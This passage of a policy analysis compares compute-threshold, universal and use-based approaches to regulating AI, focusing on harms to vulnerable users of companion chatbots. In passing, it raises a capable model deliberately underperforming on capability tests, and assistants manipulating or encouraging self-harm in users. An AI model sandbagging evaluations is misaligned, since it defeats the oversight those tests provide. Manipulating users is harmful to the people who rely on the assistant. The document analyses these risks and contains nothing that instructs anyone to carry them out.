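California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and applies its strictest rules only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must write, follow and publish a safety framework for their models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Brookings also says that no current model meets the threshold, but according to Maldonado, Grok 3 crossed it in February 2025.

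SB 53 became narrower on its way through the legislature. Legislators raised the revenue test from $100 million, dropped independent audits planned from 2030, and removed a provision letting the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. They made these changes to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

New York's RAISE Act originally combined a similar threshold with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. It also covered *distilled* models, smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) says the changes matched what the Governor's Office had asked for when the law was first enacted. Illinois has adopted the same threshold in SB 315.

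### The three federal bills

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but three substantial proposals were pending in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. That version had three tiers, and developers in each tier also had the duties of the tiers below. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes the tiers as follows, with revenue and spending counted over the previous 36 months.

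| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
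| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

Only the first row measures the model. The other two measure the company, as California's revenue test does, so two developers with identical models can have different duties. A practical reason for this is that rich companies can better afford audits. Spending is probably a better measure than revenue, because it catches well-funded start-ups. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on AI and earned $100 million over three years would avoid California's strictest rules but fall into the bill's middle tier.

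The July text would also have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days under a provisional order or 90 days under a final one. It would have overridden some state laws on frontier safety, but it expressly exempted state laws that protect minors. Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

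Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organizations for testing. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas.

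The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strictest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, including the company's own staff, and models would have to meet government standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which follows from the argument about people who never used the product. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's three sponsors, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of the rest would take 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider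 the bill's biggest problem, given the pace of AI progress.

### A companion app far below the line

*What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praising the July version of the FRONTIER Act for concentrating on "the handful of companies pushing the frontier" and leaving everyone else alone. The companies left alone probably include most makers of companion apps.

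Suppose a small company builds a companion app on a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The model's developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. A standard rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token: roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters afterwards. The total is

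6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations.

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* includes an example from the Commission's guidelines that fits the rule. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which matches the formula.

The training compute for the companion app's model is therefore about 1/14 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 1/139 of California's threshold. To reach even the EU threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on more than 200 trillion tokens. Training it took more than 10^23 operations, so the developer is probably subject to the EU's lighter duties, but those weren't written to protect lonely children.

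Turning the model into a companion hardly changes the figure. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of affectionate dialogue would add 4.8 × 10^19 operations, less than 0.01 percent of the total. Some features that worried legislators in California and New York, such as notifications and a memory for personal details, may need no training, because the company can build them into the software around the model.

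A frontier law may do little for a 13-year-old even when her assistant runs on a model far above the law's threshold. Under the July definition in the FRONTIER Act, the deaths or injuries must come from a single incident. If 60 people killed themselves over a year after an assistant encouraged each of them in a separate conversation, their deaths would not qualify.

Supporters of capability-based tiers can concede all of this. Curl and Rozenshtein separate security threats from psychological harms, and argue that a law is likely to work better the more precisely it identifies the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. For help with a weapon, that actor is usually the model's developer, who can test the model before anyone else has it. For a chatbot that tells a child it missed her, it is often the company that designed the app. Maldonado likewise wants frontier laws to cover only exceptional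 risks, and other laws to cover how people use AI. This reply is convincing if a legislature passes both kinds of law, but if it passed only a frontier law, the company that designed the child's chatbot app would have almost no new duties.

### Is computing power a good measure?

Maldonado mainly objects that the thresholds have "no strong technical basis". The Biden administration first used 10^26 training operations in an executive order in 2023, when no model on the market had reached that number. Developers can now get much of a large model's ability at a fraction of the cost by distilling it into a smaller model or compressing it. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. As a result, two equally capable models may face different rules.

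The best defence of a compute threshold is that it works as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. The law can then require developers above the threshold to assess actual capabilities, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act did by requiring large developers to set risk thresholds and assess each model against them. Some false alarms are tolerable, because the developer of a harmless model above the compute threshold just has to do some testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is worse, since the law doesn't require anyone to test models below the threshold.

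Gains in efficiency cause both kinds of error. Cheaper chips let more developers cross a fixed line. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability without crossing the line. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations today could be matched in three years with 2 × 10^25. The EU's threshold would cover both, but California's would cover only today's model, though the two models might give the same help with a weapon.

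The July version of the FRONTIER Act addressed only half of this problem. It directed the regulator to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when reviewing the thresholds, but allowed the regulator only to raise them. Cheaper hardware may be a reason to raise a threshold, if the rules would otherwise cover developers whose models pose little danger, but better algorithms are usually a reason to lower it.

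Definitions based on measured capabilities would avoid some of these difficulties. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write such a definition with industry's help and update it regularly. In *RTFB*, thezvi discusses an earlier model bill that would have put a system in its "high-concern" tier if it had at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or if its capabilities were at or very near the frontier.

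The two halves of that definition would diverge over time. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen will be just as dangerous in three years, though by then it may be far behind the frontier. Any definition that compares a model with the most advanced ones has this weakness, including the AI Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities". Maldonado's wish to keep the category small leads to the same problem. A fixed test of what a model can do is better in principle, but it is hard to design, developers have a commercial reason to run it leniently, and a capable enough model might deliberately underperform.

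The most workable rule would probably use a fairly low compute threshold to decide who has to test, and the test results to decide what else they have to do. The rule should also cover distilled models, as New York's law did before the amendments.

### Are more capable models worse for vulnerable users?

Greater capability could reduce or increase the danger to vulnerable users. A more capable assistant may notice that an 80-year-old man asked about the same tablets an hour ago, or recognize despair in a message that doesn't mention a wish to die. It may also argue more persuasively and keep up a simulated friendship for months without the lapses that remind people they are talking to software. And if an assistant is nearly always right, people may be more likely to believe it when it gives the wrong dose for a medicine. If the danger instead rose steadily with capability, a frontier law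 would protect vulnerable users indirectly, and the case for separate rules would be weaker.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the company has trained and designed the product to do. General-purpose models did better than companion apps in the simulated suicidal crises run in Singapore and at FAR.AI. If capability were the main source of danger, they should have done worse, assuming they were at least as capable. This is weak evidence, because the two kinds of product also differed in purpose and design. A better test would use the same simulated users with successive models from one company, keeping the instructions, memory and notifications constant. The conversations would have to run over many sessions, since dependence takes time to develop.

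Persuasion is the capability that most closely connects the two debates. According to Maldonado, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation can harm the user directly, and someone who is grieving or confused may find it harder to resist. The provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations may therefore have to examine a risk that matters to the woman in crisis. The 8-billion-parameter model is presumed to pose no such risk, even if the companion built on it is very good at keeping a child talking.

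## The case for giving every user the same protection

Any tiered rule misses someone, such as an adult in trouble or the user of a small companion app. A rule that covered every user of every product would protect both. Consumer-law scholars and digital rights campaigners want such rules because they think digital systems make everyone vulnerable. A company-funded think tank has different reasons for wanting the law to target practices. It thinks that vulnerability changes too quickly for the law to define, and that companies would have to pry into people's lives to find it.

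### Everyone as a vulnerable user

European consumer law usually judges a sales practice by its effect on an imaginary average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. It makes an exception for practices that target people who are easier to mislead because of infirmity, age or credulity. Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, argue that this exception has become the norm online. They borrow a definition under which a person is vulnerable to the extent that she can't prevent things that would undermine what matters to her. A supermarket shows every shopper the same shelves, but the owner of an app can record how one shopper behaves, test several versions of a screen, and then change what she sees. The owner may then build a *persuasion profile*, an estimate of which kinds of influence work best on her, and even level-headed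 people are open to some kinds.

One example is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around to find virtual creatures and hatch them from eggs. The game is free, but its developer, Niantic, sells extras such as egg incubators. Niantic decides which creatures the eggs can contain, measures how each change affects sales, and then announces short events that pair popular creatures with a bulk discount on incubators. These events can lead players to spend more than they meant to, even if they aren't young, ill or gullible.

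Helberger and colleagues add that a company's power over its users grows the longer they stay, because it keeps learning about them. They wrote this before ChatGPT existed, but it describes companion chatbots better than games like Pokémon Go, because people tell a companion why they can't sleep, which is more personal than where a player walks.

The article claims only that every user is potentially vulnerable. It calls this *dispositional* vulnerability and distinguishes it from *occurrent* vulnerability, which has materialised. All fertile women are dispositionally vulnerable to life-threatening complications in childbirth, but whether a particular pregnant woman is in danger depends on her health, income and access to a hospital. Similarly, a system that profiles its users could manipulate any of them, but someone who understands the technology runs a relatively low risk.

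A company acts unfairly when it targets users' weak points to influence what they do, not merely when it has users it could manipulate. Helberger and colleagues suggest banning some practices for everyone, such as using psychological profiles to put emotional pressure on people to buy, or discouraging them from switching to another service. They would keep the word "manipulation" out of the law because it implies intent and they want regulators to look only at the design.

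Albert, Sax and Helberger's policy brief *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls for bans that protect all users "regardless of age". It also calls for traders to have to prove that their designs don't exploit anyone's vulnerability. Von der Leyen has promised to reverse the burden of proof in the EU KIDS Act, but that proposal protects only minors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, makes a practical argument for going further. Its *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026) points out that limits on profiling protect children too, since many online harms depend on collecting their data. Companies that don't profile anyone also don't need to know which users are children.

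Galli and Novelli apply this thinking to the AI Act. They argue that the Act's existing senses of vulnerability (a trait, a circumstance or a lack of power) don't explain what AI adds. An asylum seeker, for example, depends on the border authority whether or not its officers use software. They think the Act lacks a sense of vulnerability that comes from the interaction itself. A user's vulnerability would then depend on the system's social purpose, where people use it, its autonomy, how it communicates and what it looks like. On this view, the man of 80 is more vulnerable to a talking companion in his bedroom than to a program that sorts his invoices, though his memory loss is the same.

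Their remedy needs no new legislation. The Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Sociologists use "social situation" for an encounter in which people take on roles and pursue goals, and a conversation in which a person seeks advice from a chatbot looks much like one. If courts read the phrase this way, the ban could protect anyone who talks to a chatbot. This reading is ingenious but probably a stretch, since the Act's own examples are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. And if nearly every user counted as vulnerable, only the Act's other requirements, distorted behaviour and significant harm, would limit the ban, which would in effect become a rule about conduct.

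Galli and Novelli also doubt that telling users they are talking to a machine is enough. A study they cite partly contradicts this. Luo, Tong and Fang (2019) found that purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent when a company disclosed before a sales conversation that the seller was a chatbot. This suggests that many customers react strongly to whether they think a seller is human, and that a plain disclosure can make a large difference. The finding probably applies less to companion chatbots, whose users generally know they are talking to a machine and grow attached anyway.

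The main objection to treating everyone as vulnerable is that it hides the people who need the most help. The political theorist Alyson Cole, quoted by Helberger and colleagues, complains that the concept has become so broad as to "obscure the needs of specific groups and individuals". Transformative Private Law objects instead that giving people freer choices does little about a business model that extracts value from them. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Review of Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* (2024) lends Cole's worry some support, reporting that subscription traps and pressure selling are more likely to harm consumers in vulnerable circumstances. The OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) finds that most if not all consumers may experience vulnerability, yet it sets out measures for specific groups as well as for everyone. That seems right, because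 a risk shared by everyone justifies some protection for all but doesn't show that the same amount is enough for each person.

Walczak (2026), in *From Age Gates to Accountability in AI Design*, tries to account for harm to particular groups without sorting users into them. The idea comes from disparate impact, a doctrine in anti-discrimination law. An employer that hires only people over 1.80 metres tall turns away most women, even though its rule doesn't mention sex, so it may have to show that the job requires the height and that no less harmful test would do. Walczak would extend this reasoning to children. If a feature harmed them disproportionately, its developer would have to justify it as necessary and show that no less harmful design was reasonably available. For example, the developer of a chatbot that says "I missed you" might argue that the phrase makes the product pleasant to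 use, and a regulator could reply that "welcome back" does the same.

A developer could test for unequal effects on volunteers of known ages, so nobody would have to check the age of every user. But because the test compares groups, a feature that harmed adults and children equally would pass. Walczak also leaves open whether the developer must change the design for everyone. A company could argue that a separate version for children is the less harmful alternative, and it would then need to check users' ages.

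### Banning the practice instead of defining the victim

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) wants to keep new tests of vulnerability out of the law. Its paper *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* appeared in May 2026, six months before the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. The paper argues that vulnerability fluctuates, because some advertisements are a problem only for people struggling with an addiction, and people's health and finances can improve or get worse.

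A law that told betting companies to shield "vulnerable" customers would lead to more surveillance. A company would want to know who was vulnerable, and it would have to keep checking because that can change. CIPL expects that companies would collect or infer data about health, income, behaviour and psychological traits. They might also need records to prove that they hadn't exploited anyone, and they would have less reason to adopt technologies that limit how much they know about their customers.

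CIPL would rather have the Commission spell out which practices are unfair, including manipulative interfaces, coercive requests for consent, "exploitative engagement loops" and deceptive personalisation. CIPL would keep the protections that EU law already gives to children and to sensitive data.

The centre's funders have an interest in this. Companies and the law firm Hunton founded it in 2001, and member companies support its work, according to CIPL's *Who We Are*. CIPL says it has more than 85 member companies. A POLITICO profile from about 2021, quoted in General Counsel News' *Centre for Information Policy Leadership President Bojana Bellamy Named to POLITICO's Tech*, named Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon, Huawei and Tencent as members. Some of these companies earn much of their money from personalised advertising. CCIA's *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) reports the same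 privacy worry from a roundtable that the technology trade association held in September. Helberger and colleagues also had a backer, as they partly based their article on a report commissioned by BEUC, the European consumer organisation.

CIPL's argument works well against a duty towards each vulnerable individual, because such a duty gives a company a reason to go looking for vulnerable people. It works less well against a rule that judges a design by its effect on a group of test users, because no customer has to reveal anything. It also doesn't excuse a company that has already inferred which customers are short of money and uses that inference to sell them loans. CIPL itself cites a Commission finding that 37 percent of consumers had the impression that a company knew their vulnerabilities and used them commercially. It stresses the word "impression", which is fair, since consumers can't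 see what a company knows about them.

CIPL and the consumer-law scholars would both ban manipulative design whoever the user is, but they disagree about what a regulator should have to prove. CIPL wants enforcement to target "demonstrable harm", and apart from deception, its list covers personalisation only if it "intentionally" bypasses what the user wants. Helberger and colleagues reject any test of intent, and Albert and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the trader. This disagreement could decide most cases about companion chatbots, because dependence that builds up slowly is hard to demonstrate, and a company that tuned its product for longer sessions may not have intended to cause it.

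### The compromise in the Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission announced the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026, in *Making your online experience fairer*. The Act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it.

The broadest new rule in the Digital Fairness Act, Article 10, would protect everyone. It would forbid traders to design or run online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). EU law already has a similar ban for online platforms, but Article 10 would cover any trader with an online interface, presumably including the maker of a small companion app. Because the rule is based on a design's likely effect,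 regulators probably wouldn't have to prove intent, although the draft does use the word that Helberger and colleagues wanted to avoid. The Act would also ban ten specific tricks outright, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, as Domínguez de Olazábal notes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026). The Commission could add to the list without new legislation, and could itself fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for some cross-border infringements.

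The proposal keeps a vulnerability test but rewords it. The 2005 directive refers to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The new Article 5(3) would refer to disability, age, credulity, or a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, discusses the test under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough". Both reactions make sense, because the new test accepts more causes of vulnerability but requires them to be grave. If a company aimed a sales practice at people in a suicidal crisis, the woman would probably qualify as vulnerable.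 The programmer probably wouldn't, because many people are tired and in debt. Most people who are merely lonely probably wouldn't qualify either.

Article 13 deals with the privacy problem that CIPL raised. It would ban personalised pricing that uses profiling and is reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to process more personal data to find out. This knowledge standard may be tolerable for prices, because a company that profiles its customers often already knows a lot about them. But pricing software could learn to charge more to people who shop at three in the morning without anyone labelling them as distressed.

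The Commission dropped a wider protection that its impact assessment had favoured, a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the article on advertising. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (Busch, Fletcher and Ledger, 2026) had recommended a ban that covered temporary vulnerabilities, even though the project behind it had support from Apple, Snapchat and TikTok, among others.

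Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions. For the most part, it would require companies to let users turn them off. The Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone but decided against it, partly because that would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that 58 percent of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to be able to opt in. That figure leaves out everyone who didn't want action, so it is weak evidence of what consumers in general prefer. The lobby groups have reacted predictably. BEUC backs the proposal in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), while CCIA criticizes it in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026).

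### Persistent memory, on or off for everyone

Anyone who writes a single rule for all users has to decide which user to write it for. Persistent memory in companion chatbots illustrates this difficulty. The software typically saves notes from earlier sessions and adds the relevant ones to the model's input when the user returns, so the chatbot can ask how a job interview went.

Legislators who wrote the rule for the average adult would probably let companies leave memory on, provided they explained it and offered a delete button. That would suit the programmer, but the 13-year-old would get a companion that keeps a record of what upsets her, and the man with memory loss might forget that the button exists. The 2005 directive's exception for vulnerable consumers would rarely help either of them, because it covers practices likely to distort the behaviour "only" of a clearly identifiable group,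 and memory may affect everyone a little and some people a great deal.

If legislators wrote the rule for the child, memory would be off for everyone, as it is under California's protective default for users who have not been checked. The programmer and the woman in crisis would both have to explain themselves again every evening. Busch and colleagues warn that overly intrusive rules can also push vulnerable users towards less safe, unregulated services. An unregulated app that remembers its users would attract them.

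Suppose that memory gives 95 of every 100 users 1 unit of benefit each and causes the other 5 users 10 units of harm each. Leaving memory on for everyone gives a total of 95 − 50 = +45, compared with zero if it is off. Legislators who looked only at the total would leave it on, and five people would bear all the harm. If the harm were 30 units each, the total would be 95 − 150 = −55, so they would turn memory off and 95 people would lose something useful. Their decision would change at 19 units of harm per person, but nobody has measured the actual harm.

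A conduct rule might avoid this choice by allowing a chatbot to remember things for anyone, but forbidding the company to use what it knows about people's feelings to prolong a conversation or bring them back. Suppose such a rule removed 80 percent of the harm and 10 percent of the benefit. In the worse case, the total would be 85.5 − 30 = +55.5, which is better than having memory either fully on or fully off. The rule also wouldn't require anyone to prove their age.

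Whether a real rule could do as well depends on how reliably a regulator can tell the uses of memory apart. "You took your heart tablet at eight" is a record, while a notification that reads "You sounded lonely last night, come and talk" is meant to draw the user back. A question about yesterday's interview could be either. A regulator could check the company's own experiments to see whether its engineers chose the version of memory that produced the longest sessions. But some people may become dependent because the chatbot remembers them and is always kind, even if an inspector would not object to any single message. In the example, their harm would be part of the 30 units that remain.

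Changing the default would probably do little for these people. If memory is on by default and users can turn it off, as Article 17 might require, those most attached to the chatbot are likely to be the last to do so, and they may be the first to turn it on if it is off by default. Busch and colleagues would therefore make a safe default harder to change and add specific safeguards for vulnerable users. For the 13-year-old, the safeguard could be a parent's consent, but the company can ask for that only if it knows she is a child.

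## The case for tiering by use, with vulnerability as one factor

Supporters of use-based tiers think a company's main duties should depend on the purpose it sells a product for, which it knows even if it doesn't know that one of its users is 13. A regulator can still take account of vulnerable people by first deciding how dangerous a purpose is and then raising or lowering the tier according to who the product is for. Regulators of medical devices have worked roughly this way for decades, and the EU's AI Act borrows much of their method.

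### What an auditor can do with a purpose

A company declares a product's purpose before release, so a regulator can set the duties before anyone is harmed. The declaration also gives an auditor something definite to test. If a company sells software that reads brain scans to tell whether a stroke came from a clot or a bleed, the auditor can run it on a thousand scans that doctors have already diagnosed and count the errors. Nobody could write a comparable test for an assistant that people use for everything, because there is no list of things it is supposed to get right.

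A product's purpose also predicts the kind of harm an error would cause. Drugs that dissolve clots can kill a patient with a bleed, so an error by the stroke software may be fatal within hours, whereas an error by software that sorts CVs deprives someone of an interview. A compute threshold wouldn't separate the two, because a small model might do either job. Age doesn't help much either, since a misread scan endangers a 35-year-old patient as well as an 80-year-old.

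The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accounts for vulnerability through the patients named on a device's label. Its 2025 paper for its advisers, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, separates a device's *intended use* (its purpose) from its *indications for use* (the patients and conditions it is for). A manufacturer that wants to add children to the indications needs evidence about children. It doesn't need to check each user's age, because most of the digital mental health devices that the FDA has authorized require a prescription, so a doctor usually decides who gets them. A doctor who has met the woman in crisis can judge whether a talking app is a sensible treatment for her, which a sign-up form can't do. But no doctor screens the users of an app that anyone can download, and most of the new chatbot laws are about apps of that kind.

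### Three classes and a grid

American law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only *general controls*. The manufacturer must register, keep a quality system and report problems, but generally doesn't need a review before sale. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, may also need *special controls* written for that type of device, such as clinical data or particular warnings. The manufacturer usually has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale or, if there is none, ask the FDA to classify a new type. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on its equivalence to another device.

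A device's class partly depends on how well its manufacturer can contain the risks. By that logic, a therapy chatbot might belong in Class II if it reliably referred suicidal patients to a human, and in Class III if it didn't.

The three classes have no separate entry for vulnerable patients, but an international framework for software does. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, published it as *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). It covers software that has a medical purpose of its own and isn't part of a physical device. It sorts this software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output matters to what happens next.

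| Patient's condition | Output only informs | Output drives management | Output treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

Category IV has the highest impact. Software "treats or diagnoses" if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It "drives" management if it guides the next test or treatment, and it "informs" if it sets out options or gathers data without prompting action that soon. A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or lasting disability. A serious condition normally allows more time, so a user has a chance to notice a mistake. Non-serious conditions progress slowly and need only minor treatment.

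Vulnerability affects which row an app falls in. One mark of a critical situation is a target population that is "fragile with respect to the disease or condition", and the IMDRF gives pediatrics as an example. In a serious situation, the population isn't fragile. Suppose a company sells an app to treat moderate depression in adults. A regulator might call the condition serious, which puts the app in category III. If the company extended the app to 12-year-olds, it would probably move to category IV. The same change would move an app that only described the available treatments from category I to II.

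The IMDRF's own example is less clear. It places software that diagnoses meningitis in children in category IV, partly because the population is fragile. But meningitis can also kill adults quickly, so software that diagnoses it in adults would probably be in category IV too.

Fragility doesn't determine the category by itself. Another of the IMDRF's examples is software for elderly patients with several chronic illnesses, which collects readings from wearable sensors and tells caregivers about a racing heart or signs of a chest infection. The IMDRF puts it in category I on the grounds that the information won't trigger immediate action and the condition isn't normally urgent, though a caregiver might consider a racing heart urgent. Moving from the serious to the critical row adds one category, while moving from informing a patient to treating one adds two in either row. The purpose therefore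 counts for more than the population, as supporters of use-based tiers think it should.

The framework has a second adjustment, for people who are less able to spot a mistake. If lay users rely on software for a serious condition without specialist support, regulators should treat the condition as critical. The IMDRF puts an app that calculates insulin doses for diabetic patients in category II, apparently assuming that a clinic supports them. The same app would move up to category III for a patient without that support.

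The man of 80 is in much the same position. An app intended to tell him whether to take another heart tablet would probably be in category III, whereas one that only kept a record for his doctor would be in category I. His assistant has no category because its provider has never declared either purpose. If a manufacturer declares several conditions, the software takes the highest category that any of them would give it, so a manufacturer that is honest about a wide range of medical uses risks a higher category.

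The grid is not a binding classification, and the IMDRF says regulators would need to do more work before using it as one.

### Wellness as a way out

An American manufacturer can't avoid medical device law with a disclaimer alone. The FDA may infer a product's intended use from the company's statements, the product's design or how it is distributed. But in 2016 Congress excluded software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" from the definition of a device, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. *General Wellness* (2026) explains how the FDA applies this exclusion.

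A company can promote a chatbot as a way to manage stress without making it a device, but claiming that it helps treat an anxiety disorder takes it out of the wellness category. A carefully worded wellness claim may still mention anxiety. One of the agency's acceptable examples is software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety". Two chatbots with identical code could therefore fall into different categories, even though the 13-year-old might tell either of them the same things about school.

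These wellness products avoid FDA device rules in two ways, according to a table in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. Software for general health, with no link to disease, isn't legally a device. Software that connects a healthy lifestyle with a chronic disease gets *enforcement discretion*, which means the FDA chooses not to enforce any device rules that apply. The agency could probably start regulating the second kind without new legislation, but not the first.

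A wellness product must also be low risk. It fails if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or involves an intervention or technology that may endanger people without specific controls. None of these tests refers to who the user is. A regulator could perhaps apply the last one to a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but the agency's examples are all physical: tanning lamps, implants, skin lasers, electrical brain stimulation and drawing blood. The agency also excludes products with body sensors if they give treatment guidance or refer to specific diseases outside the permitted wellness claims. If it applied that rule to conversation, a "stress" chatbot that told the woman she had clinical depression might lose its exemption.

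As a result, almost no products are in the tier with real duties. The FDA told its advisers in November 2025 that tens of thousands of mental health apps were on sale, most of them wellness products it had never reviewed. It had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI and fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, but no device that was both. The trade news site MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no medical device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way. A company with a therapy-like chatbot can run clinical trials and seek authorization, or it can market the chatbot for relaxation and start selling. Making the device tier stricter would only make the second choice more attractive.

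### The FDA's imaginary therapist

The agency's questions to its advisers in November 2025 show what a use-based tier might look like if companies did enter it. The agency described an imaginary device, a language model that talks like a therapist, which a doctor prescribes for home use to adults 22 and over who have major depression and aren't in therapy. In this scenario, the manufacturer then widens the device's use in steps, first selling it without a prescription, then letting it diagnose depression as well as treat it, and then extending it to several conditions related to sadness. The agency separately asked what would change if the patients were 21 or younger.

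The committee was more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate to severe depression, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). It wanted good evidence, including trials by independent investigators over a substantial period, before a device worked without human involvement. For the adult version, it also suggested a single-tap button for reaching further help, including emergency services, whereas Adam's Law provides for a direct connection to a crisis line only for children. A tier based on the purpose of treating depression would make such a button an obvious safeguard for the woman in crisis as well.

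For children and adolescents, the committee went further. It wanted manufacturers to develop the device for each age group, perhaps with different functions as a child grows up, and to involve child psychiatrists. It called for large, well-controlled trials and suggested limits on screen time. It also saw benefits for young people who can't see a therapist because of stigma or a parent's resistance. So the committee demanded more and different evidence for young people, but didn't propose barring them from the product. It also asked for a clearer division between wellness and medical care for children, to avoid "scope creep". The wellness exemption makes that division easy to blur.

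In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers far more than mental health. It proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how bad the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. These two scales resemble the two sides of the IMDRF's grid. Vulnerability would be a further consideration. The agency is asking whether software for patients is riskier than software for clinicians because patients are less able to judge an answer, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains.

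The paper also points out that a conversation may begin with general information and become more directive, a problem that did not arise under the old classes. The man of 80 might ask what his tablets are for, then describe how he feels, and end up with an instruction to take one. On the grid, the software would have moved from informing him to treating him within ten minutes, though nobody had declared treatment as a purpose. The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That may be sensible for software that can produce almost any text, but it gives up some of the main advantage of use-based tiers, which is that an auditor can test the product before release.

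The FDA's discussion paper isn't draft guidance, and formal policy may be months or years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which functions are devices or how the two scales relate to Classes I to III. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two scales but asks the agency to leave out software that doesn't meet the statutory definition of a device. Wellness chatbots would then stay outside the framework, however well the scales worked.

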